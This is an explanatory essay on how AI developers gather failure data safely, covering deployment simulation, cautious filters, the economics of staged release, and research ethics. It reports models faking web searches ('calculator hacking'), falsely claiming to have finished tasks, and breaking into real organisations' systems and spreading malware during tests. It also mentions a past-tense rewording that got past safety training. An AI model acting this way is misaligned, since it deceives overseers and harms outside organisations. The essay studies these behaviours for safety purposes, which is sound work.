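To test the idea, Bengio and colleagues built an "exploding bandit" with ten levers. Each lever had ten yes-or-no features, and its average reward was the number of its features that were on a hidden list. Each pull added random noise to the reward. The agent knew the features but had to infer the list from its rewards, and it tended to choose levers it expected to give high rewards. If a reward exceeded a set level, the bandit exploded and the episode ended. This imitates a business in which the most profitable actions are also the most dangerous. Episodes also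 ended after 25 pulls or if the filter rejected every lever.

They ran 10,000 episodes for each of several filters and thresholds. One filter had unfair access to the true list. It almost eliminated explosions at low thresholds, but explosions were common when it allowed a 10 per cent risk per pull, since 25 pulls at that risk have a 93 per cent chance of causing at least one. The filter that averaged the theories had no explosions at low thresholds and many at higher ones.

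The cautious filter's results depended heavily on *α*. With *α* near zero, it rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions and little reward. With *α* near 1, it rejected few actions, and explosions were frequent. In between, it performed much like the averaging filter, sometimes with less reward and more explosions. At large values of *α*, it also usually underestimated the risk of actions with a 50 per cent chance of an explosion.

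So the experiment gives little reason to prefer the cautious filter to the simpler one. There were 1,024 possible lists, all equally likely at the start, so a 95 per cent guarantee requires an *α* below about 0.00005, and at that level the filter is extremely conservative. A realistic set of theories would be vastly larger, and Bengio and colleagues list efficient computation and excessive caution among the open problems.

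### Whether such caution stops the learning

The obvious objection is that a system that avoids every doubtful action won't learn much. Abstaining, like withholding a flagged output, produces no evidence about what would have happened. Asking for help does produce evidence, but someone has to answer, and Liaw and Plaut doubt that every deployed system can have a human supervisor.

Defenders reply that a system needs less help as it gains experience, and the theorems of Plaut and his co-authors support this. The decline can be extremely slow, though. In the 2025 paper by Plaut and colleagues, the limit on the number of questions over *T* steps grows roughly as

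*T*^((2*n* + 1)/(2*n* + 2)),

where *n* is how many numbers it takes to describe a situation. If we ignore constants, a million steps require about 32,000 questions when *n* is 1, but about 530,000 when *n* is 10. To bring the rate down to 1 per cent, the system needs a hundred million steps in the first case and 10⁴⁴ in the second. Describing a conversation would take far more than ten numbers.

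Real systems may do much better than this limit. In the theory, the system starts with no knowledge, but a developer can start with millions of recorded conversations, which Plaut and colleagues expect would reduce the number of questions considerably. An assistant that produces 200,000 outputs a day and asks about only 1 per cent of them would still ask 2,000 questions a day. If each takes three minutes, answering them would require about 13 full-time supervisors. A large company can easily afford that, but users may not be willing to wait for the answers.

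A more serious worry is that the system may not ask for help when it should. The proof requires a perfect measure of how unfamiliar a situation is, but Plaut and colleagues call detecting unfamiliar inputs a major open problem and say their algorithm is not ready for practical use. Attackers make dangerous requests look ordinary, so the system may fail to ask for help in the cases where it most needs it.

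Caution also depends on having a safe alternative. A filter may contribute to a death by withholding a correct answer about how to treat an overdose, or by letting through a wrong one. For such requests, the developer can't avoid irreversible risk by withholding answers, and has to compare that risk with the risk of giving them. Even where a safe alternative exists, these methods, if their assumptions hold, make the probability of disaster small but not zero, so someone still has to decide what probability is low enough.

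The mentor's answers are useful to a developer collecting failure data because they show what the system should have done, but they don't show what the flagged output would have caused. Plaut and colleagues suggest that future systems might learn caution from experiences that are bad but not catastrophic, as someone who has had serious food poisoning becomes more careful about food. A developer could similarly let through only outputs whose harm someone can repair, and learn about catastrophes from simulated cases.

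### Which failures of language models are irreversible

The definition of catastrophe in Plaut, Zhu and Russell covers any irreparable harm, including serious medical errors as well as attacks on critical infrastructure. For a language model, whether a harm is irreparable often depends less on the text than on what happens next:

| Failure | Can someone undo the harm? |
|---|---|
| A false statement in a draft | Yes, if someone corrects it before anyone relies on it |
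| Faulty code | Usually, if it runs on test data first |
| Deleted files | Only if there is a backup |
| Money sent to a fraudster | Only if the bank can recover it |
| Publication of private messages | No, because people may have read or copied them |
| Usable instructions for making a weapon | No, because nobody can make the recipient forget them |
| Advice that contributes to a suicide or a fatal overdose | No |
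| A model copying itself to outside computers | Only if someone finds and deletes every copy |

Irreversibility alone is a poor reason to prohibit something. When OpenAI's model posted its contest results on GitHub, the disclosure couldn't be undone once other contestants had seen them, but it probably hurt nobody. A sensible prohibition would cover harms that are both serious and irreversible.

Some harms become irreversible only as they accumulate. One flattering reply does little damage, but months of them may lead a lonely user to give up friendships that are hard to recover. A filter that evaluates each output separately would classify each reply as reversible. A company can make a similar mistake on a larger scale if it expands a service in individually harmless steps until people can no longer do without it.

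Developers can also make some failures reversible. If an agent moves files to a recoverable folder instead of deleting them, or holds each payment for a day, the same mistakes do far less harm. The developer can then let through more flagged actions of these kinds and observe their effects. No such precaution exists for advice to someone in a suicidal crisis, so under this view the developer would have to learn about those failures without showing the flagged answers to the people at risk.

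## The view that failures should be collected without exposing the public

A developer could extend this restraint to reversible harms as well. On this view, harming people to learn something is unjustified if the developer could have learned it without harming anyone. Medical researchers have long had such a rule. *The Nuremberg Code*, a response to Nazi experiments on human beings, requires an experiment to produce useful results "unprocurable by other methods or means of study". *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* extends the rule to new technologies, on the grounds that introducing one is in effect an experiment on society. Under this version, the people introducing a technology should first exhaust the other reasonable ways of learning about its risks, such as laboratory and field tests.

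This rule requires a developer to exhaust the alternatives before exposing the public, but other rules have to limit the harm after that. Its strength depends on how good the alternatives are and on what counts as the same knowledge. *Ethical Frameworks for Conducting Social Challenge Studies* (2025) proposes asking whether an alternative would match a live study in validity, scale and realism. Hardly any alternative will pass a strict version of this test, so a developer could use it to justify almost any release, while a loose version would let a critic always ask for one more simulation.

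### Taylor's model of learning about catastrophes

In *Online Learning 2* (2016), Ryan Carey describes a model devised by Jessica Taylor in which a system may cause as many catastrophes as it likes while it explores. They do no damage, because they happen in a simulation or because the system only proposes actions for people to evaluate. The system must then choose one policy for real use, and that policy must almost never cause a catastrophe. For each request, a policy's score is

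payoff = reward − (risk of catastrophe) / *τ*,

where *τ* is the tolerance for risk. If the reward is at most 1 and *τ* is one in a million, a certain catastrophe costs 1,000,000.

Suppose a policy causes a catastrophe on one kind of request, which makes up one request in a million. If the developer simulates ordinary requests, it will need a million trials on average to see the first catastrophe. Taylor proposes instead sampling the kinds of requests that the developer guesses might cause catastrophes. If 1 per cent of these requests are of the dangerous kind, the first catastrophe appears after about 100 trials.

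A sample like this makes the danger look 10,000 times as common as it is, so the algorithm divides the penalty for each catastrophe by 10,000, which reduces it to 100. The average penalty per trial is 1 with either way of sampling, but the developer no longer has to wait for an extremely rare event with an enormous penalty. The algorithm also caps the penalty. If at least one policy carries no risk, the cap doesn't distort the choice, because a policy dangerous enough for the cap to change its average score can't come close to the best one.

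The proven limit on the number of trials grows with the square of the range of possible payoffs. The guess reduces this factor from

(*b* + 1/*τ*)² to (*b* + *a*(*b* + *ε*))²,

where *b* is the largest reward, *ε* is the shortfall from the best policy that the developer will accept, and *a* measures how wrong the guess may be. If *b* is 1, *ε* is 0.1 and *a* is 100, the limit falls by a factor of about 81 million. The tolerance *τ* has disappeared from the formula, so a stricter tolerance doesn't require more trials.

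### Why the guess is hard to make

The improvement depends on the guess containing what Carey calls a grain of truth. For each policy, the guess must give every request at least 1/*a* of its true share of the policy's catastrophes. If *a* is 100, the developer can waste 99 per cent of the trials on harmless requests and still have the guarantee. But if the guess gives no weight to a kind of request that causes half of a policy's catastrophes, no value of *a* is large enough, and the policy may look much safer than it is.

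Carey thinks this condition may be very hard to meet, because the guess has to be roughly right for every policy and every request. In practice, the developer must have at least faintly imagined every way the system can fail. A tester who tried only direct requests, for example, would have given no weight to the same requests reworded in the past tense, which got past a model's safety training. Failures that nobody imagined are also the main reason to want data from real use.

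In *Learning with catastrophes* (2016), Paul Christiano proposes training an adversary, a second AI system rewarded for finding situations in which the system being trained causes a catastrophe. The two play several rounds before each real task, and every catastrophe becomes a training example. The system may act for real once the adversary stops finding catastrophes. People then don't have to think of every danger themselves, but the adversary must be good enough to find any dangerous situation the real world might produce. Christiano says that the approach has serious problems and that he doesn't expect it to work on its own. Someone also has to recognize a catastrophe from the record of what happened, and a powerful system's harmful actions might look inoffensive to a human judge. He would therefore use a team of people and AI systems that is more competent than the system it judges.

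Taylor's model also requires the developer to know how often each request occurs in real use and to keep exploration separate from deployment. The follow-up, *Online Learning 3*, drops both requirements. At each step, the system either has its action checked, in which case it sees the result but earns nothing, or acts for real without seeing the result. Over *T* steps, the number of checks and the regret both grow roughly as *T*^(5/6), so a million steps require about 100,000 checks, ignoring constants. However, the system now needs an advance estimate of each risk that is never too low and not much too high overall, which *Online Learning 3* acknowledges would be very difficult to obtain.

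Both versions also assume that the system cannot escape the simulation. Carey points out that if it can, which was a theoretical worry in 2016, the developer can no longer allow failures during exploration.

### How deployment simulation works

Deployment simulation doesn't require a guess at where the failures are, because it uses requests that people have actually made. Williams and colleagues describe five steps:

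1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, and cut each one off after one of the user's messages.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search these replies automatically for kinds of failure that nobody has listed yet.
4. Have another AI model count the replies that show each known kind of failure. The resulting rate is the forecast for real use.
5. After the release, count the same failures in real conversations by the same method, and compare.

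Staff can train later models on the failures from steps 3 and 4, which no user has seen. The last step instead gives the developer a record of how far off its forecasts were, which most safety tests don't provide.

Williams and colleagues applied the method to about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations across four releases, from GPT-5 in August 2025 to GPT-5.4 in March 2026. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including hateful content, unsafe help with self-harm, invented facts and false claims to have finished a task.

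For GPT-5.4, the team publicly registered its forecasts in advance so that it could not adjust them to fit the results. It filed the first version on 6 March 2026, before the model's release. It then made the simulation more realistic and filed its final forecasts on 20 April, after the release but before anyone on the team had looked at the outcomes. The team later found two mistakes in the figures it was using for comparison and corrected both, even though this made the simulation look less impressive.

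### How accurate the forecasts were

A developer deciding on a release will first want to know whether it will make a failure more or less common. Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with a set of difficult prompts that OpenAI already used to judge new models. When the real failure rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation correctly predicted the direction in 12 of 13 cases (92 per cent), compared with 7 of 13 (54 per cent) for the difficult prompts.

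These percentages make the simulation look somewhat better than it is. Only four of the 13 cases concerned GPT-5.4, and the rest were reconstructions of earlier releases. Three of the six errors by the difficult prompts were ties, because those prompts drew no extremist content from any of the models and so predicted no change. When smaller changes are included, the simulation is right in 20 of 27 cases and the difficult prompts in 16. The simulation also doesn't need a special set of prompts for each kind of failure.

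Forecasting the actual rate is harder. OpenAI reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so if a failure occurs in 10 replies per 100,000, a typical forecast would be about 7 or 15. That is accurate enough to be useful, but for GPT-5.4 the simulation did no better overall than assuming that each failure would be as common as it had been with the previous model. Many of the rates had hardly changed, but among the 11 kinds of failure whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation was closer than that assumption in 8. Developers most need a warning when a new model behaves differently from the last one, and the simulation is probably most valuable in those cases.

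The simulation can also reveal new kinds of failure, although the evidence for this is a single case. GPT-5.1 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had performed a search. Williams and colleagues call this calculator hacking, and it was the only significant new kind of misalignment they knew of in the ChatGPT conversations they studied. When they simulated the release of GPT-5.1 after the fact, their automated search found it. If the method had existed before the release, OpenAI could have known about the fault before any user encountered it.

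The same fault produced the worst forecast, which was for calculator hacking. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their large errors to differences between the simulated and the real system, such as how the browser behaved. To separate the causes, they replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. They estimate that with a perfect copy of the real system, the largest error would have been about 2.5 times. Forecasts should therefore improve if engineers can make the copy better, but a developer relying on the March forecast would have been badly misled about one of its 20 categories and couldn't have known which.

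OpenAI says its experiments couldn't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. On a service that handles a million messages a day, a failure just below that rate would happen almost five times a day. Developers therefore still need testers who deliberately search for rare failures, and those testers again have to guess where to look.

### Replaying public conversations

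Only the developer has recent logs, so outsiders can't repeat the exercise. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tested a substitute called WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Participants got free use of older ChatGPT models and explicitly agreed to the release of their conversations with identifying details removed, which is much clearer consent than a default setting in an app.

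Williams and colleagues replayed about 100,000 old WildChat conversations and found them surprisingly informative about how people would fare with a 2026 model. Forecasts from WildChat were wrong by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent logs. The old messages also produced calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at a rate similar to the real one, although the fault didn't exist when people wrote them.

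Sheahan and Carroll then replayed 10,000 WildChat prompts with 15 models from four companies and had an OpenAI model judge the replies. Eleven of those models also appeared in published results from Petri, Anthropic's tool for generating test conversations, and the two methods ranked them almost identically. This is surprising because Petri tests for serious misconduct such as deception, while WildChat is mostly brief everyday exchanges. They offer two explanations and don't know which is right. Everyday failures may be a good predictor of how a model behaves when the stakes are high, or Petri's overall scores may mostly reflect everyday failures too. If the second explanation is correct, neither method provides much information about the failures that matter most.

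The public data were much worse for agents. Six of the tracked failures, such as lying about tools or falsely claiming to have completed a task, are closely tied to work in which the model takes actions, and the errors for these were about 37 times as large as for the others. About two thirds of the conversations in the WildChat sample had at most two user messages, so the sample contains very little that resembles an hour of unattended work.

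### What a replay leaves out

A replay needs conversations from an earlier release, so people had to use GPT-5 before anyone could simulate GPT-5.1. The method therefore makes later releases safer only after people have encountered failures in earlier ones. A company launching its first product has no conversations of its own to replay. Public data can help if the product is an ordinary chatbot, but not if it is a kind of product that nobody has used.

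Old conversations may also be a poor guide to how a much more capable model will behave, because people will ask it for different things. In the releases that Williams and colleagues studied, changes in what people asked for mattered less than flaws in the simulation, but they warn against treating the results as evidence about a sudden change in capabilities. They also excluded business customers, OpenAI's coding agent and conversations with attached files, so the forecasts cover much of ChatGPT's use but not necessarily the riskiest part.

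Replaying logged conversations also carries some risk for the users in them. OpenAI removed identifying details automatically and published only totals, but a replay still puts private conversations to a new use, and they could leak. This risk seems small compared with that of showing people harmful answers.

A more basic limit is that a replay doesn't show how users would respond. Suppose the hypothetical developer replays a day's conversations with a new model and finds that the filter flags 3,000 outputs instead of 2,000. That is useful to know before release, but even reviewers who read every flagged output couldn't be sure whether 1 in 20 would do harm.

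Williams and colleagues tried simulating longer conversations, but in early experiments this didn't noticeably improve the forecasts. However, those forecasts predicted how often bad replies would occur, and a grader can't always recognize a harmful one, as with the deleted spreadsheet rows.

### Simulating agents

An agent's next step depends on what its last one did to the outside world. A single session can include hundreds of actions on files, websites and other programs, and a developer usually can't recreate all of those files, websites and programs as they were. If the developer lets an unreleased model act on the real ones, it may cause the harm it is trying to forecast.

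OpenAI avoids this by having another AI model simulate the outside world. When the agent under test issues a command, the simulator makes up a plausible response. Williams and colleagues tried this on about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI staff had used the company's coding agent. They gave the simulator the record of the original session, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of past commands and responses, and read-only access to network services.

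They then showed a judge, based on GPT-5.4, pairs of real and simulated sessions and asked which was real. The judge chose the simulated session 11.6 per cent of the time without the extra information and 49.5 per cent of the time with it, about what guessing would produce. The measured rates of misbehaviour were also close to the real rates when GPT-5.4 replayed its own sessions.

These results are strong for a problem that looked very hard, but GPT-5.4 was both the simulator and the judge, so it may have missed its own mistakes. A simulated response can also look realistic but differ from what the real system would have returned. If an agent deletes a shared folder, the simulator can report that the command succeeded, but it has no information about which colleague needed the files.

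### When a test harms outsiders

The alternatives so far assume that a test can't hurt anyone. In July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test and broken into Hugging Face's systems, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs. According to its report, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the review found three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real organizations' systems.

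The models were doing exercises that required them to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Their instructions said they had no internet access, but the test machines were online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the outside company that built the exercises. One model attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target. Another published a piece of malicious software in a public repository, where it stayed for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. Anthropic managed to reach two of the three organizations, and neither had noticed anything.

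The first review also missed some transcripts, and in August Anthropic found a fourth incident among them. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. The earliest of the four incidents dated from January, so it went unnoticed for more than six months. Developers can't claim to collect failures harmlessly unless they can tell whether their tests have harmed outsiders.

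Some tests may be more dangerous than a release. Anthropic ran the models without the safeguards it adds for customers, to measure the models' full abilities. It believes those safeguards would have blocked the behaviour. A public release of the same models would have exposed far more people to ordinary failures, but probably not to this one.

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures than alignment failures, because the models had been misinformed. By September it had changed its mind, and it now thinks the models dismissed good evidence that the systems were real and were reckless in pursuing the task. Anthropic hadn't anticipated this in its tests before release, which never included an exercise that gave mixed signs of being real and couldn't be solved within its proper limits. In terms of Taylor's model, Anthropic had given no weight in its guess to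 the situation in which the failures occurred.

The simplest remedy is to isolate tests properly, and Anthropic believes this alone would have prevented all four incidents. But isolation makes tests less realistic, and some testers want the realism. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate test in which the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access. The model took a series of unauthorized actions in that test too.

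A sealed test also produces failure data that are harder to interpret. Anthropic simulated its most worrying incident, which involved malicious software and also Mythos 5. In the simulation, that model took a severely harmful action in about 80 per cent of runs, and two newer models did so in about 30 per cent. Before doing so, the newer models always stated, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. Their behaviour might therefore show recklessness, or only a correct judgement that nobody could get hurt. Mythos 5 had mistakenly said the same thing during the real incident.

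## The view that those exposed, or the state, should decide

The five answers so far all let the developer decide how much harm to risk. On this view, the decision should belong to the people exposed or, if there are too many of them to ask, to a public body that acts for them, because the developer receives much of the gain from a release while other people bear much of the harm. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems, for example, they harmed a company that had never agreed to take part in the test.

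### Why a developer's own limit may be too high

Suppose letting 100 flagged outputs through would do $10,000 of harm to each of five people and produce failure data worth $30,000 to the developer. If the developer expects to pay only $5,000 in compensation, it gains $25,000 by going ahead, although society as a whole loses $20,000.

Companies bear some of the harm themselves. *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (Choi, 2026) models a business that gives AI systems access to its own data. If a break-in would do it enough damage, the business may use a more capable system less, because such a system would need broader access. But harm to outsiders doesn't reduce its profits, so in some cases it still uses more AI than is best for society.

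Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, apply the same reasoning to the size of a test. In their model, a developer can try a system on a limited number of users and then decide whether to release it to everyone or withdraw it. The best number of testers is

*κ* × (*αΛN*/*κ*)^(1/(1 − *α*)), up to a maximum of *κ*,

where *N* is the population and *κ* is the number of testers that makes the test certain to be informative. The exponent *α* is below 1, which means that the first testers teach the most. *Λ* is the expected later gain per person from having the information, divided by the expected net harm of exposing one more person now.

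The developer's *Λ* is higher than society's because it leaves out most of the harm to others, and because developers in the model are optimists. With a population of a million, a *κ* of 100,000 and an *α* of 0.5, the best test has 1,000 people if society's *Λ* is 0.02, but a developer with a *Λ* of 0.06 would choose 9,000. A developer that suffers none of the harm to others doesn't test at all and releases to everyone immediately, as long as people will pay for the product.

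Economists' usual remedy is to make the developer pay for the damage. This works in the economic model if the developer and society agree about the risks, but a developer that thinks harm is impossible expects to pay nothing and releases anyway. A regulator could instead charge developers in advance for expected harm, and charge optimists more, but developers would then pretend to be pessimists. A company also can't pay more than it has, so liability does little to prevent very large harms.

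Guerreiro and colleagues therefore propose that a regulator set the maximum number of testers, look at the results, and then approve the release or order the developer to withdraw the system. The regulator doesn't need to know what the developer believes. However, this result holds partly because the model measures welfare by society's beliefs. If those beliefs are wrong, the regulator will set the wrong number.

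### Learning by waiting

How much a regulator should allow depends on whether evidence about harm arrives without a release. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, assume that it does. In their model, each sector of the economy can switch to a new technology that improves faster than the old one but may turn out to have disastrous uses. If the disaster comes, some sectors can't switch back. The longer society goes without a disaster, the less likely it is that one is coming:

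chance of a disaster after *t* quiet years = *μe*^(−*λt*) / (1 − *μ* + *μe*^(−*λt*)),

where *μ* is the chance at the start and *λ* is how quickly a disaster would arrive if there were going to be one. In their numerical example, *μ* is 20 per cent and the average wait for a disaster is 20 years. The chance falls to about 8 per cent after 20 quiet years and 3 per cent after 40.

A sector should switch to the new technology once the extra output outweighs the expected loss, which is small if the sector could easily switch back. In the example, damage in an affected sector is one to five times its output, and half the sectors can't switch back. The best plan takes about 40 years to reach every sector. If the technology improves faster, the plan takes almost 60 years, because a more powerful technology also does more damage when people misuse it. These figures are illustrative rather than forecasts,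 since they depend heavily on the assumed damage.

Companies that count only their own losses adopt a new technology too soon, and possibly in the wrong uses first. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of AI disinformation, which could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for social media companies. A uniform tax slows adoption everywhere but can't change which uses come first, while a temporary ban on the most dangerous uses can change that if the regulator knows which they are.

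All of this assumes that society learns at the same speed whether one sector uses the technology or all of them do. Acemoglu and Lensman consider this reasonable because people can recognize many misuses before a technology is widespread. The assumption is less plausible for failures that developers discover only in use. For example, nobody would have learned by waiting that a spreadsheet macro written by a chatbot deletes data the user wanted to keep.

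### Learning by release

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, makes the opposite assumption, that only use reveals harm. His model has two periods. If a release can be reversed, releasing to everyone in the first period is worth

*b* − *μd* + *δ*(1 − *μ*)*b*,

where *b* is the benefit in each period, *d* is the damage if the system is harmful, *μ* is the chance that it is, and *δ* is the weight given to the second period. The last term is the value of continuing only if the system proves harmless.

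Let *b* be 1, *d* be 4 and *δ* be 0.9. A regulator that expected to learn nothing would refuse any release with *μ* above 25 per cent. If it expected to learn from the release, the limit would be about 39 per cent. When *μ* is 30 per cent, for example, the first period has an expected loss of 0.2, but the second has an expected gain of 0.63.

If the release is irreversible, a regulator has more reason to hold back. With the same figures and a *μ* of 20 per cent, it should begin with about 69 per cent of the population, although it would have released to everyone if it had expected to learn nothing. Gans compares the two kinds of learning by their effect on the size of the first release, relative to a regulator that expects to learn nothing:

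| Source of evidence | Release can be reversed | Release can't be reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Use of the system | Larger | Smaller for an optimistic regulator, but possibly larger for a pessimistic one |
| Time or laboratory study | No change | Smaller for an optimistic regulator, no change for a pessimistic one |

In Gans's model, the best choice for a reversible technology is to release it to everyone or to nobody rather than run a small trial, because the chance of noticing harm rises in proportion to the number of people exposed. Guerreiro and colleagues recommend small trials because they assume that developers learn the most from the first testers. The economic case for phased release therefore depends on how quickly the amount learned from each additional user falls.

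### A speed limit that moves with the evidence

In practice, developers learn both from use and from the passage of time. Suppose a system can serve up to 100,000 people. For every thousand users, it brings a benefit of 1 unit a month if it is safe and does net harm of 3 units a month if it is dangerous. There is a 20 per cent chance that it is dangerous. A month's use by 10,000 people would show whether it is, but the developer can't take the system back from anyone who already has it.

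Over two months, releasing to everyone is worth 2 × (0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 300) = 40 to society. Starting with 10,000 people and expanding in the second month only if the system is safe is worth 2 in the first month and 74 in the second, a total of 76, so the trial is better for society. But a developer that bears only a third of the harm would prefer the full release, which it values at 120, to the trial, which it values at 84.

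Society prefers the trial to both a full release and no release whenever the chance of danger is between about 14 and 65 per cent, so people who disagree widely about the risk may still agree on the trial. The developer prefers a full release unless the chance is above 33 per cent. A regulator could settle the matter by capping the release at 10,000 people and raising the cap if the results are good.

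In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) study this kind of cap in a much more general model. At each date, a company chooses the scale of a technology, meaning how far it is developed or deployed, and can never reduce it. Information comes from increasing the scale and from waiting, and the two can interact, since some side effects appear only after both enough use and enough time. The company knows at least as much as the regulator, who doesn't know how the company learns or exactly how far the company's interests differ from society's.

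The regulator could use taxes, a fixed cap or many other policies. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that an adaptive speed limit gives the best result in the worst case. It works as follows:

1. The regulator uses its own evidence to work out what scale it would choose if it ran the company, allowing for what it might learn later.
2. It makes that scale the cap. The company may choose any scale up to the cap, without paying a tax.
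3. As new evidence arrives, the regulator recalculates. The cap can rise or stay where it is.

The first step of the proof is the case where the company knows nothing that the regulator doesn't. No policy can then do better than letting the regulator choose the scale, so no policy can guarantee more than that. The second step is to show that under the speed limit, society never does worse than this on average. The company is keener to expand than society is, so it stops below the limit only when it has seen evidence bad enough to deter even a company that discounts the harm, and society then benefits from its restraint.

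In the example, the developer would stop expanding if it thought the chance of danger was above 50 per cent, while society would want it to stop above 25 per cent. Suppose a trial is less conclusive than expected and the regulator raises the cap, but the developer has private evidence. The developer won't expand if that evidence puts the chance of danger at 60 per cent, but it will at 40 per cent, and society can then expect to lose 0.6 a month for every thousand new users. The speed limit ensures that, on average, society does at least as well as if the regulator had chosen the scale using its own evidence, but it doesn't make the developer reveal what it knows.

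Koh and Sanguanmoo also prove that, when there are finitely many possible scales, of the policies with this guarantee, only the speed limit never gives the regulator a reason to abandon it partway through. This matters because a company that expects the regulator to change the policy can plan its release to influence the next decision. The results still hold if waiting also gives society time to make the technology safer.

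The model assumes that scale is irreversible, which is right for an AI model that anyone can download but too pessimistic for a chatbot that runs on the developer's own servers. If the developer in the example could withdraw the system, society would prefer to release it to everyone whenever the chance of danger was below 25 per cent, up from 14 per cent. The model also assumes a single company, a technology that is simply good or bad, and a regulator that can observe and enforce the scale. When an AI agent can act on other people's computers, it isn't obvious what the regulator should measure.

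The theorem leaves the hardest decisions to the regulator, such as how many benefits would make up for an injury. The example assumed a ratio of 3 to 1. Koh and Sanguanmoo say that where the limits should be, who should set them and how to enforce them are questions for democratic debate. Writing in June 2026, they doubted that AI warranted such limits yet, because more powerful systems had not caused significant harm. The next month, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into other organizations' systems.

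### Release as an experiment on society

These economic models add up gains and losses, so they can justify injuring a few people to benefit many others. Ibo van de Poel, a philosopher of technology, starts instead from what an experimenter owes the people in the experiment. In *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology*, he treats the release of a new technology as an experiment on the people it may affect.

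Van de Poel examined three codes of research ethics and sorted their articles under four principles: avoiding harm, doing good, respecting people's autonomy, and justice. He then adapted them to technology, where the risks are less well known than in medicine and often affect whole groups.

The result is a list of sixteen conditions, seven of which concern avoiding harm. Experimenters should exhaust the other ways of learning about the risks, monitor the experiment, contain the risks, expand gradually and be willing to stop. They should also avoid making society dependent on the technology or less able to recover from surprises. Two other conditions require a reasonable expectation of social benefit and a clear division of responsibilities.

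The other seven concern the people exposed. Experimenters should inform them, let them influence the experiment, and let them withdraw. A democratically legitimate body should approve the experiment. Vulnerable people should be excluded, receive extra protection, or benefit especially from the technology. Hazards and benefits should be distributed fairly, and harm should be reversible or, if it can't be reversed, compensated.

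A careful phased release can satisfy most of the conditions about avoiding harm. OpenAI's procedure, for example, includes monitoring, gradual expansion and a way to stop. But it gives the people exposed little control over their exposure. The company's leadership makes the decision, and although users can stop using ChatGPT, someone targeted by a fraudster who uses it cannot withdraw.

Van de Poel allows a stronger moral reason to override any of his conditions. The conditions can also conflict with the purpose of the experiment. For example, a developer that excludes people in a mental health crisis protects them from flagged answers but learns little about the failures that endanger them most. The conditions specify who should approve a harm budget but not how large it should be.

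### What a medical trial would require

Medical research offers an example of stricter rules. The Declaration of Helsinki, a code for doctors who do research on people, requires an ethics committee to review a study's plan before it starts. Participants must give informed consent and can leave. Researchers must monitor the risks and be prepared to change or end the study. The declaration also puts participants' rights and interests above the knowledge a study may produce, which rules out trading those interests for knowledge, as a bandit algorithm constantly does.

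Suppose the invented developer wants to let 20 of its 2,000 daily flagged outputs through. Under similar rules, it would first submit a plan to outside reviewers, explaining why replays and paid testers couldn't answer the question and specifying which results would end the study. It would show the outputs only to people who had agreed to see them, and it would pay for treatment and compensation if anyone was hurt.

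This would protect users fairly well, but the trial could underestimate how much harm the same outputs would do to unsuspecting users. People who know that an answer may be harmful will probably check it more carefully, especially the confident users who tend to volunteer.

### The EU's rules on real-world testing

European law already applies some of these ideas to AI. *Article 60* of the EU's AI Act lets companies test high-risk systems in real-world conditions if they follow a written plan. The original wording, reproduced in activeMind.legal's *Article 60*, covers only the systems in the Act's Annex III, such as those used in hiring or law enforcement. A 2026 amendment extended the article to products under certain EU safety laws and added *Article 60a*, which lets member states allow tests of products under a further group of safety laws.

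People must freely give informed consent before they take part. According to Springlex's *Article 61 Informed consent to participate in testing in real world conditions* (2024), the company must tell them the test's nature, aims, conditions and expected duration, and any inconvenience it may cause. The 2024 text of the Act also lets them withdraw at any time without giving a reason. It limits a test to six months, which can be extended by another six, and requires that people can effectively reverse or disregard the system's predictions, recommendations and decisions. A national authority must approve the plan, but in many countries the plan counts as approved if the authority doesn't respond within 30 days.

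The reversibility requirement resembles the view that developers may not risk irreversible harm. It suits a system that ranks job applicants, because an employer can ignore the ranking. It would be hard to meet for a chatbot that advises someone on a drug dose, because nobody can reverse the advice once the person has taken the drug.

Under the Act's original timetable, the testing rules applied from 2 August 2026. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, reports that the amendment postponed the main duties for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027 and other deadlines to August 2028. Until those main duties apply, the Act may in some respects require more of a company that tests an Annex III system on volunteers than of one that simply sells it. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are excessive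 and calls the changes more cosmetic than real.

These testing rules don't cover an ordinary chatbot release. A general chatbot is not a high-risk system unless its provider intends it for one of the listed uses, and offering it to the public does not count as a test under the Act. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) explains that the Act regulates general-purpose models separately, according to their capabilities. The makers of the most capable models must assess and reduce large-scale risks. Since 2 August 2026, companies have also had to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system, but they don't have to ask for users' consent before showing them outputs that a filter would otherwise withhold.

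### Consent from people who never use the product

Even the strictest of these rules requires consent only from participants. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues found that in most reported generative AI incidents they studied, the people harmed were not using the system. A developer can't get consent from the future victim of an impersonation, because nobody knows who that will be.

If the developer could identify everyone at risk, requiring them all to agree would give each of them a veto, however large the benefits. If 1,000 people each independently had a 1 per cent chance of refusing, the chance that they would all agree would be about 1 in 23,000. Informed consent also requires information about the risks, and developers collect failure data partly because they lack that information.

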